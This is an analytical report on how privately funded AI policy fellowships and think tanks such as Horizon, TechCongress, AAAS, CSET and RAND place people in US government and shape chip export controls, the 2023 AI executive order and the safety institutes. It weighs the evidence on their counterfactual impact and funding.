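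A permanent job in the host office is better evidence of demand than a placement rate near 100%, because the office then pays the salary itself. TechCongress has long taken the same view. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation for the organisation, described such a job as its clearest form of success. TechCongress expected offices that had seen a technologist at work to create permanent technology posts. At that time, Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had each hired a fellow.

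The 27% may include alumni who have since left Congress. TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", but it reached that number by adding the five newcomers to everyone who had made the same move before. It doesn't say how many have left, or how many took existing posts that an office would otherwise have filled with someone else.

The placement totals are approximate. The 130 fellows reported in December and the 15 who started in January add up to 145, but Khan gave the total as "nearly 140" in the summer of 2026. Roll Call counted 16 new fellows, one more than TechCongress did. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion about the programme.

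### The money

Horizon depended heavily on one foundation at first. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings. That is 39% of the $30.1 million in grants to Horizon that Grantable found for 2022 to 2024. Another $7.5 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage giving accounts for other donors, so their names do not show whose money it was.

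The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, and named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters. Horizon has since grown much larger. Granted AI, another grants database, lists annual revenue of $13.1 million and assets of $20 million, but doesn't give the year. TechCongress relies less on any single funder, and says that none provides more than 20% of its budget. It also refuses money from companies.

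### From retention to effect

The 90% retention rate may partly reflect whom Horizon selects, since it looks for people who are likely to stay. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon has to choose fellows who will accept government pay over the long term. It also has many applicants to choose from. In another advert from early 2026, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*, it reported well over 1,000 applications to its latest fellowship round. If that round produced the class of 35, Horizon took fewer than 3.5% of applicants. People who can win such a place probably have other ways into policy.

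A programme's retention rate can be much higher than its effect on the number of people in policy. In an invented example, 90 of a programme's 100 fellows stay in policy afterwards, but 70 of the 100 would have entered policy without it. The retention rate is 90%, but the programme has added only 90 − 70 = 20 people to the field, an effect of 20 percentage points.

In its 2027 call, Horizon offers a mid-level fellow $150,000 for a year in salary and regular stipends. At that rate, 100 fellows cost $15 million, before staff and training. If 90 of them stay in policy, that is about $167,000 for each person who stays. If 70 would have entered policy anyway, the programme has added 20 people at $750,000 each. If only 30 would have entered anyway, it has added 60 people at $250,000 each. To estimate the cost per person added, a donor therefore needs to know how many would have entered anyway,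 which none of the AI programmes reports.

The number may be lower for AI fellows than for most people who want a government career. Horizon does not require policy experience. Khan writes that many TechCongress fellows have never worked in government, and that Congress is hard to enter without experience or connections. Without a fellowship, an engineer who had neither might well have stayed in industry. A fellowship may also bring someone into government years earlier, or into a better post, and the subtraction does not count those benefits.

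However, adding 20 people to the field does not necessarily give government 20 more experts, because some of them will take permanent jobs that similar applicants would otherwise have held. The subtraction also counts a research assistant at a think tank the same as the lead technology adviser on a Senate committee, and retention figures do not measure whether either of them changed a policy.

### What the evaluations tested

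Founders Pledge, which advises donors, called Horizon "one of the best bets" for supporting new talent in technology policy. It had interviewed several current and former fellows and several other people who work in or around American policy. They all praised Horizon's ability to find good placements. The fellows also felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all of them planned to stay.

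Founders Pledge's assessment is reasonable evidence that Horizon can find good placements for its fellows, but Founders Pledge wrote that it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers. It reported no interviews with rejected applicants, whose careers would have given some idea of what the fellows might have done otherwise. It also did not trace any policy decision to see whether a fellow had changed it.

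Founders Pledge also argued that more money would let Horizon expand without necessarily displacing other funders. Horizon said in its January 2026 advert that staff capacity was its biggest obstacle to a larger fellowship. Donations can pay for more staff, but Horizon still has to find and train them, so it may take time for extra donations to increase the number of fellows.

Shorr's evaluation of TechCongress has similar limits. He interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors, four of them Democrats and three Republicans, and had no comparison group. He considered the programme's success "clearly evident" from its placements, its reputation, the satisfaction of fellows and offices, and the two permanent hires. His stated aim was to learn what makes a fellow useful, and he wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses. He put some suggested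 corrections in a separate confidential report.

### Fellows and finalists

No evaluation of an AI policy fellowship appears to have compared fellows with rejected finalists. The closest study, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), covers other public-service fellowships. It used records from four American programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. It followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts, using job histories from public professional profiles, and compared fellows with finalists who received no offer or no placement.

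The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share of fellows with government jobs rises from 20% before the programme to 75% after it, while the finalists' share rises from 20% to 45%. The estimated effect is the fellows' 55-point rise minus the finalists' 25-point rise, or 30 points. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting difference in family background.

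Linos and colleagues also found a thirty-point gap between fellows and finalists in the first year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the programme. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to have a job, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked rather than whether they had a job. This is good evidence that a fellowship can keep people in government who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

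It is also good evidence that many fellows would have entered government anyway, since 57% of the finalists who did not become fellows worked there at some point in the following years. That share can't simply be subtracted from Horizon's 90%, because it counts anyone who held a government job at any time and leaves out think tanks. But it makes it unlikely that all or nearly all of Horizon's alumni owe their policy careers to the fellowship.

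The 30-point estimate may be too high even for the programmes in the study. Selectors presumably preferred candidates who seemed most committed to government, and those candidates might have stayed longer even without a fellowship. The method removes such a difference only if it affects people's careers equally before and after they apply. Some agencies can also hire a fellow directly at the end of the term, which may account for part of the gap in the first year. Linos and colleagues could not separate the effect of direct hiring from other possible causes, such as the fellows' experience or contacts.

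The effect could be larger for AI, because technical people have better-paid alternatives and fewer of the rejected finalists might enter government without a fellowship. It could also be smaller, because Horizon counts policy jobs outside government as a success. Finalists in the study were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, and some AI researchers in universities and private institutes work on policy. Under Horizon's broader definition, more of the rejected finalists would count as having stayed in the field, and the gap would shrink.

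Horizon could run such a comparison itself, because it grades applications, interviews candidates and keeps a database of them. It could follow the people who came just below the cut-off as well as those just above it. However, Horizon also helps people it has turned down. The *Program Director* advert asks for someone to steer candidates who "narrowly miss one program's criteria" towards another Horizon programme. If those candidates then find policy jobs, a simple comparison would understate what Horizon as a whole achieves, so Horizon would need to separate the rejected finalists it later helped from those it did not.

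## What is documented about fellows in Congress

Career figures show where fellows went, but not what they did in Congress. Most public information about that comes from journalists and from fellows and programmes describing their own work. Congressional staff write in the member's name, so a finished bill or letter does not show who drafted it.

### Horizon fellows and the Senate's plans for AI

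In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, led an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His main partners were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. That October, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that each of these three partners had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, also had a fellow, who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both involved in developing AI rules.

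Horizon had people in several of the offices that mattered most for AI, but this may reflect demand from the offices as much as any plan of Horizon's, because senators working on AI policy had the most reason to want a specialist. TechCongress lists all four of these senators, and both committees, among the hosts of its own fellows. In January 2023, for example, TechCongress fellow Andre Barbe joined the Commerce Committee's Republican staff to work on AI, semiconductors and data privacy. These offices were evidently willing to take technologists from more than one programme, so without Horizon some might have found another outside-funded fellow.

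Lazzaro's article gives evidence of where the fellows worked and who paid them. Lazzaro wrote that they were "directly influencing AI policy", but did not identify a provision that a fellow wrote or a decision that a fellow changed. Someone who works on AI for a senator who is leading on AI almost certainly contributes something, which could be anything from background memos to the main terms of a bill.

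Horizon has given two slightly different accounts of who decides what fellows work on. In November 2023 its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host organisation decide together. Two years later Horizon told a reporter that the host alone drives the work. The earlier account is probably more realistic. A fellow with a speciality looks for an office that wants it, and an office that takes a fellow because it lacks technical knowledge can't closely direct the technical part of the advice, though it can still ignore the advice.

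The most specific proposal under discussion at the time was a licensing system for AI, which Blumenthal had put forward with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Licensing is one of the stronger forms of regulation, because a company needs the regulator's permission before it can act. The fellow from OpenAI was in Blumenthal's office while the plan was new. To show that the fellow shaped it, an investigator would need to know whether Blumenthal already favoured licensing when the fellow arrived, and what the fellow added to the drafts.

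The fellow's background doesn't settle the matter either, because licensing could appeal both to people who fear catastrophic risk and to a leading company that expects to get a licence more easily than its smaller competitors. The senators on the Judiciary Committee also heard from the industry directly when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at a subcommittee hearing. TechCongress says one of its fellows helped to organise that hearing.

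Congress did not adopt licensing. By December 2023, Schumer was warning that a comprehensive, bipartisan AI law would be very hard to draft (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). In 2025, much of the AI debate in Congress was about whether to ban states from making their own rules. Quartz reported that the ban failed twice in five months. Hawley complained to Quartz that technology companies "flood the zone" in Congress. Companies including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year.

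In late 2026 members of the House were still working on a law for the most advanced models, but the proposals had become milder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting. Her new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements. Such duties can be demanding, but a company that meets them does not have to wait for a regulator's permission. Any contribution the fellow in Blumenthal's office made in 2023 did not lead to licensing.

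### A chip export bill from Senator Banks's office

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that his office had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his staff worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, to draft letters about the chip maker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced a bill to restrict chip sales.

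On 2 June 2025, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren released a letter to Nvidia objecting to its reported plan for a research centre in Shanghai. They warned that the centre could help China's military and expose American chip designs to theft or coercion, and they gave Nvidia until 20 June to answer their questions (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility*, 2025).

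The bill was the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. It would make a company offer its advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or another country under an American arms embargo, but it would not ban exports outright. *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) quotes National Review's explanation that American customers would use this right of first refusal when a chip company applied for an export licence. Banks submitted the bill with Warren as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed the text on 2 September.

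Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The silence is weak evidence either way, because an office has little to gain from discussing a junior employee's work with a reporter who is investigating that employee's sponsor. The newspaper dates the letters to the fellowship but does not make clear whether the fellow was still in the office when Banks's staff drafted the bill.

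Other people had good reasons to want such a bill. Warren had her own staff, and she argued that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, released when the Senate approved the amendment that October). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, had urged Senate leaders to keep the measure in the defence bill. When Banks introduced it as a separate bill on 6 November, the original cosponsors were Warren, Schumer, Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and Democrat Chris Coons (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

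The Examiner found the fellowship suspicious because many effective altruists also support controls on chip exports to China. But a senator who worries about the Chinese military, a startup that can't get enough chips and a funder who worries about catastrophic risk could all support the same bill. So the fact that the bill suited some of Horizon's donors is weak evidence of who shaped it. A provision that only those donors wanted would be better evidence.

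The bill also had strong opponents. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the leaders of the relevant committees to leave it out of the final defence bill, saying that compliance would stop legitimate sales indefinitely. Nvidia also opposed it, and Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he distrusted the company's reasons (*Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*).

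The attempt to put the measure into the defence package failed, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reports. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved in the opposite direction, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.

In February 2026 Warren described her next bill with Banks as a "re-work" of GAIN and a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee had just approved. The House bill included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported her remarks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met privately with her and also met the Banking Committee's Republicans. Amodei had long argued for restricting chip sales to China and could make that case to the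 senators in person, so a fellow's advice was at most one of several influences on them.

Banks introduced the Senate bill in late April. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists five cosponsors, among them Warren and Cotton. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to attach chip restrictions, including provisions from this bill, to the next defence act. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. An updated version would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

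Banks was still pressing for tighter controls long after the 2025 letters. If the fellow had left by then, that suggests the position was Banks's own. However, it is not public whether the fellow left or took a permanent job in the office.

The evidence that other Horizon fellows worked on export controls is firmer, because it comes from profiles that Horizon published. The Washington Examiner found two such profiles. One fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where her work included "supporting export controls". The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. Both received offers to continue in government.

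The committee fellow's profile is still vague. "Supporting export controls" could mean arguing for tighter controls or preparing briefings for colleagues who had already decided what they wanted. The same committee approved the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, but nothing published connects her to that bill.

A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical of both. The newspaper also counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split makes it less likely that Horizon serves one party, but it does not rule out a shared interest among fellows in chip controls, which have supporters in both parties.

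### Technology companies and the AAAS fellows

In autumn 2023, AAAS sent six AI specialists to congressional offices as a rapid response team. Five had doctorates in AI technology. Their term ran until August 2024, and their subjects included AI ethics, intellectual property and human rights.

That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had paid part of the programme's cost. AAAS estimated that the companies provided about 35% of the money and that foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. If all six fellows cost the same, the companies' share would pay for about two of them.

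The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He proposed it to AAAS's chief executive at a dinner in July 2023, and within weeks AAAS had decided to send the fellows that year. Mundie said it was his personal initiative and he had not discussed it with any company he worked for, although he had told friends about it. He also gave a small amount of his own money. Mundie, who had close ties to the AI industry, helped start a new group of congressional advisers in about three months, while Congress was considering how to regulate that industry.

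AAAS said the companies had no say in whom it hired or where the fellows went. Congressional officials said they had too little money and too few staff to avoid such arrangements, and that workers and consumers still came first. Ethics campaigners saw a conflict of interest.

AAAS's rule on hiring stops a company from choosing a sympathetic person for a particular office, but a fellow may still know who helped to pay for the fellowship and hope to work for one of those companies later. The five companies also don't always want the same rules. Nvidia, for example, gains from selling chips abroad in a way that OpenAI does not. Asia Business Daily reports what the fellows were there to study but does not mention any bill that changed because of their advice, so the evidence against the companies is no stronger than the evidence against Horizon's donors.

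AAAS has continued to place AI specialists in Congress. Wood (2025), writing for the University of Texas at San Antonio, reported that Guenevere Chen, a professor of electrical engineering there, was one of six AI fellows chosen from more than 230 candidates for congressional appointments in 2025–26. Chen's subject is AI and health. With about 38 candidates for each place, AAAS could easily have replaced any of the six with another qualified person. The program's influence therefore depends less on the work of a particular fellow than on whether the office would have had an AI specialist without the program.

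### TechCongress fellows on their own work

Victoria Houed, the TechCongress fellow in the Speaker's office, told Roll Call that she had worked in 2020 on a bill to expand broadband in poorly served areas and had helped write a report on competition in digital markets. TechCongress likewise claims that its fellows helped draft the House antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies.

These statements are good evidence that a fellow took part, since many colleagues could contradict a false claim about such a prominent report, but they are little evidence of how much a fellow contributed. TechCongress lists the antitrust subcommittee among its hosts, so more than one fellow may have worked on the report alongside the subcommittee's regular staff. A fellow could have helped by explaining how an app store works or by arguing for a particular remedy. The report's recommendations are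 also only advice until Congress acts on them.

Lars Erik Schonander came to TechCongress from the Foundation for American Innovation. He had been briefing congressional staff on technology and told Roll Call that it felt odd to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. He then spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. He helped write proposals for renewing the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which spends billions of dollars on turning science into commercial products.

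Fellows also work on spending programmes that attract much less attention than AI regulation, as Schonander did. A knowledgeable fellow may have more influence over the details of an obscure programme, because fewer people compete to advise the committee on it. But Schonander did not say which proposals were his or which ones the senators changed. He said the year gave him a passion for the work more than a skill.

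TechCongress makes larger claims for other fellows. It says that one or more of them managed an investigation into the allegations of Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, and "drove" the enactment of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bans imports from China's Xinjiang region. The last claim is the strongest in the list because it concerns an enacted law. But TechCongress does not name the fellow or explain what they did, and the law needed support from many members who had never hosted a TechCongress fellow. TechCongress also raises money, which gives it an obvious reason to overstate its fellows' role.

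### Changing a bill without changing a position

In all of these cases fellows had access to policymakers, and in several they helped make policy. None of the cases shows that a member of Congress changed position because of a fellow, but that is a demanding test, and a fellow could have considerable influence without meeting it.

Many members of Congress want to act on AI before they know what to do. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him and say "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. A staffer in that position can choose the problem, find the experts and write the first draft without having to change the member's mind.

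Even a member with firm views leaves many choices to staff. A senator who wants fewer advanced chips to reach China could support a right of first refusal, a two-year ban or a permanent ban. These options would affect Nvidia and its customers very differently, and a fellow who understands the chip market could affect which one the senator picks. This influence would not show up in voting records, because the senator would have voted for some restriction anyway.

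A fellow's influence also depends on whose advice the office would otherwise have used. Hammond pointed out that Nvidia employs plenty of chip experts but that its revenue affects their advice on export rules. A fellow could change a bill considerably if the office would otherwise have relied on those experts, but perhaps very little if it would have called a think tank that shared the fellow's views. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, asked why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. A permanent specialist would also have views and influence, but would not depend on an outside sponsor for a salary.

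Tracing a fellow's influence on a bill would require drafts from before and after the fellow arrived, and testimony from the colleagues who decided which changes to keep. Some of this material may already be in the plans and progress reports that AAAS collects from its fellows. A researcher with access to the plans could compare them with later bills to learn which projects the office had in mind near the start of the fellowship. The plans would be less useful for learning what the office intended before the fellow came, because the fellow helps negotiate them.

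## Think tanks and executive government in the United States, Britain and Brussels

The president and federal agencies can act on AI without a new law from Congress, so an adviser in the executive branch may affect policy sooner than a congressional fellow. The Biden administration limited chip exports to China in October 2022 and issued an executive order on AI a year later. By several accounts, people who had worked with Jason Matheny helped prepare both.

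### Jason Matheny and the money behind his institutions

Matheny worked in global health and later ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led by Matheny. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected more demands for government action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice in advance. It also worried that national security officials cared too much about keeping a technological lead and too little about accidents and arms races.

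The foundation meant CSET to prepare its staff, students and affiliates for important policy jobs, as well as to do research. However, four of the seven founding team members whom the foundation described had already held government posts. For example, William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese technology, and Dewey Murdick had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. These four had little need of the foundation's help to make contacts in Washington, but its money let them work on AI together and recruit younger people.

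In 2019 the foundation wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million over three years. It may have reconsidered and decided that CSET no longer depended on him. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $8 million from January 2021, which brings the total for the three grants to about $102 million, although the usual figure in press reports is $97 million.

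Matheny held senior posts at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how he brought in Ben Buchanan, who was on CSET's founding team and directed its CyberAI project. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

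Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in government, so he was not an outside-funded fellow in the usual sense. His earlier work also had donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a $2 million grant in 2019 for the project he directed, and the foundation added $3 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the think tank that Matheny recruited him from, which is a looser connection than paying him while he advised the president.

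In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government, and he still held the post in May 2026 (RAND, 2026). After he arrived, Open Philanthropy made several large grants to RAND. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It also gave $14 million for biosecurity, including money to train people for that field, though Politico had reported that grant as $10 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the executive order.

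Four smaller gifts followed. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records $2.5 million more for the training programme and research fund. Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million that July for several initiatives, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for the centre of that name. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records the last gift, $2.5 million, partly for a new centre on China. The seven gifts total $46 million.

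In every case the foundation left the spending to Matheny's discretion, and it believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Even if the guidelines work perfectly, money can affect which questions RAND has time to study. RAND says it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be too big, complex or new for its usual clients.

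### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced export controls that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the controls a landmark in US-China relations. Another CSIS paper, *Where the Chips Fall*, describes how they also restricted the software and machinery for designing and making chips, and the components China would need to build such machinery itself. One provision applied to individual American citizens and green card holders. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that firms had to suspend some of their work in China immediately unless they got exemptions.

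People from CSET had argued for such measures well before. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls with other countries on the equipment for making advanced chips. Saif Khan, who had repeatedly argued for chip controls in CSET publications, joined the National Security Council in April 2021. According to CSET, their former colleague Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime in 2022 to a commission that advises Congress on China. The news site Semafor later described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the administration's attempt to restrict chip exports.

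Researchers recommended a policy, some of them moved into the White House, and the White House then adopted something similar. This is better evidence of influence than there is for the Senate fellows, because the researchers' proposals were on record before their appointments. But demand may explain these appointments too, since the administration may have chosen the researchers because it already wanted to restrict chips.

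Matheny had left the White House four months before the announcement. Ambrose instead names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as the architect. Sullivan had the authority to make agencies cooperate, which no academic on loan to the government had. Both men may deserve the title, but we can't tell from it which decisions each of them made.

Restrictions also had wide support outside the network. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, Republicans wanted more of them, and the trade war with China had started under the first Trump administration. A federal commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Matheny sat on the commission, so its advice was not fully independent of his, but he was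 one of several members.

Some restriction was therefore likely without CSET, and its former staff probably had more effect on the design of the controls than on whether they were imposed. In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, the editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk compared Biden's controls favourably with the end of Trump's first term, when the government had blacklisted the phone maker Xiaomi. He thought the new controls were technologically literate, legal and large enough to matter. In the same issue, Slesinger guessed that a small White House team had driven the work and called in outside experts. Slesinger had worked in government but said he had no inside knowledge of this team. Comparing successive drafts of the rule with CSET's papers, especially on technical thresholds, would be a better test of CSET's influence.

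The controls also don't fit well with Open Philanthropy's reasons for launching CSET. The foundation had warned that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make the risks of AI much worse. Sullivan's stated aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" over China. Many people who fear catastrophic risk support chip controls, but a donor could not have predicted this policy from the 2019 grant page, and might have expected CSET to argue against the controls.

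The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration later rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but does not say which rule. It was most likely a broader rule on worldwide chip sales that Biden issued in January 2025, because limits on sales to China evidently remained. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing said the chip was nine times above the export control limit.

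### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

RAND staff were advising Washington on AI months before the executive order. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had worked with Matheny at the National Security Council and the science office, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. In April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not yet final. Politico, which obtained the email for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, also reported that Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

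Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney presumably had this fear already, since he said the testimony underscored it.

In October Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner published the remark. By "new export controls" he probably meant that month's update, which closed loopholes in the 2022 rules. Biden signed the executive order on 30 October.

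Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4 of Biden's executive order, on safety and security. RAND's spokesman described the contribution as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. In section 4, Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency, to develop safety standards for AI. He also required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", very capable general models that could threaten national security, to report on their training and safety tests.

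Both statements are known partly from a hostile letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. In it, Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, accused RAND of having had an "outsized role" in the order and demanded documents. The two accounts are compatible, because the White House could have treated a long draft as a first suggestion. They give different impressions of RAND's importance, and only the drafts could show how much of RAND's wording was in the order Biden signed.

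Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. If so, RAND and the White House agreed on a lot. But Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he may have been recommending provisions that the White House was already preparing, perhaps with RAND's help. Cruz's letter also contains mistakes, so his claim about the six recommendations needs checking against the order's text. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. He also listed Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board, although Matheny had left it nine months earlier, according to VentureBeat.

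The order did not include licensing, the most ambitious proposal that Matheny and Alstott had made, so despite RAND's access, its leaders did not get everything they had recommended. The White House may not have rejected licensing, though, because a president would probably need Congress to create a licensing system.

It is harder to judge what the order would have contained without RAND. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that many officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. He had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre, so he was partly defending his own record, but his point is fair for that department. Other outsiders were also ready to give advice. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups with links to effective altruism, some of which wanted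 limits on advanced models. One of them had already met two dozen lawmakers. Without RAND, the White House might have got similar ideas from another group linked to effective altruism.

RAND's role is still the best documented of these cases. Matheny, Politico and RAND's spokesman all agreed that RAND had given the White House material for the order, whereas Senator Banks's office would not discuss whether its fellow had worked on his chip bill. RAND almost certainly contributed to section 4, but it is much less certain that it changed the government's overall approach to AI.

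Donald Trump revoked the order, along with whatever RAND had added to it, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

### The American and British AI safety institutes

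The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies with no power to regulate. They mainly test advanced models, for example to see whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The American institute, inside NIST, had $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. Britain had promised its institute about £100 million until 2030 and had already hired dozens of researchers. Spread evenly over seven years, £100 million is about £14 million a year, so the two annual budgets differed less than these totals do.

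The American institute was so small that one senior appointment could make a large difference. In April 2024 NIST named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. Conservative and liberal publications both objected. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) called him a leader of effective altruism and accused Biden of turning a neutral agency into a weapon against the industry. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* complained that the institute had fast-tracked him into the job. VentureBeat reported that members of Congress had earlier raised concerns about a possible AI research partnership between NIST and RAND.

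Records of who else NIST considered could settle the complaint about fast-tracking. The complaint about Christiano's beliefs is harder to test, because an investigator would need to show that he chose tests that another qualified scientist would not have chosen. Araujo and colleagues found that the British and Japanese institutes also concentrated on safety evaluations, and that the British example had strongly influenced the other two. So the American institute would probably have tested models for dangerous abilities under a different head of safety, although Christiano could still have affected which abilities it tested first. He was a government appointee recruited from a network, and no outside body paid him to be there.

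Britain had started earlier, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute two months later. Araujo and colleagues write that its staff included some of the best AI safety experts in the world.

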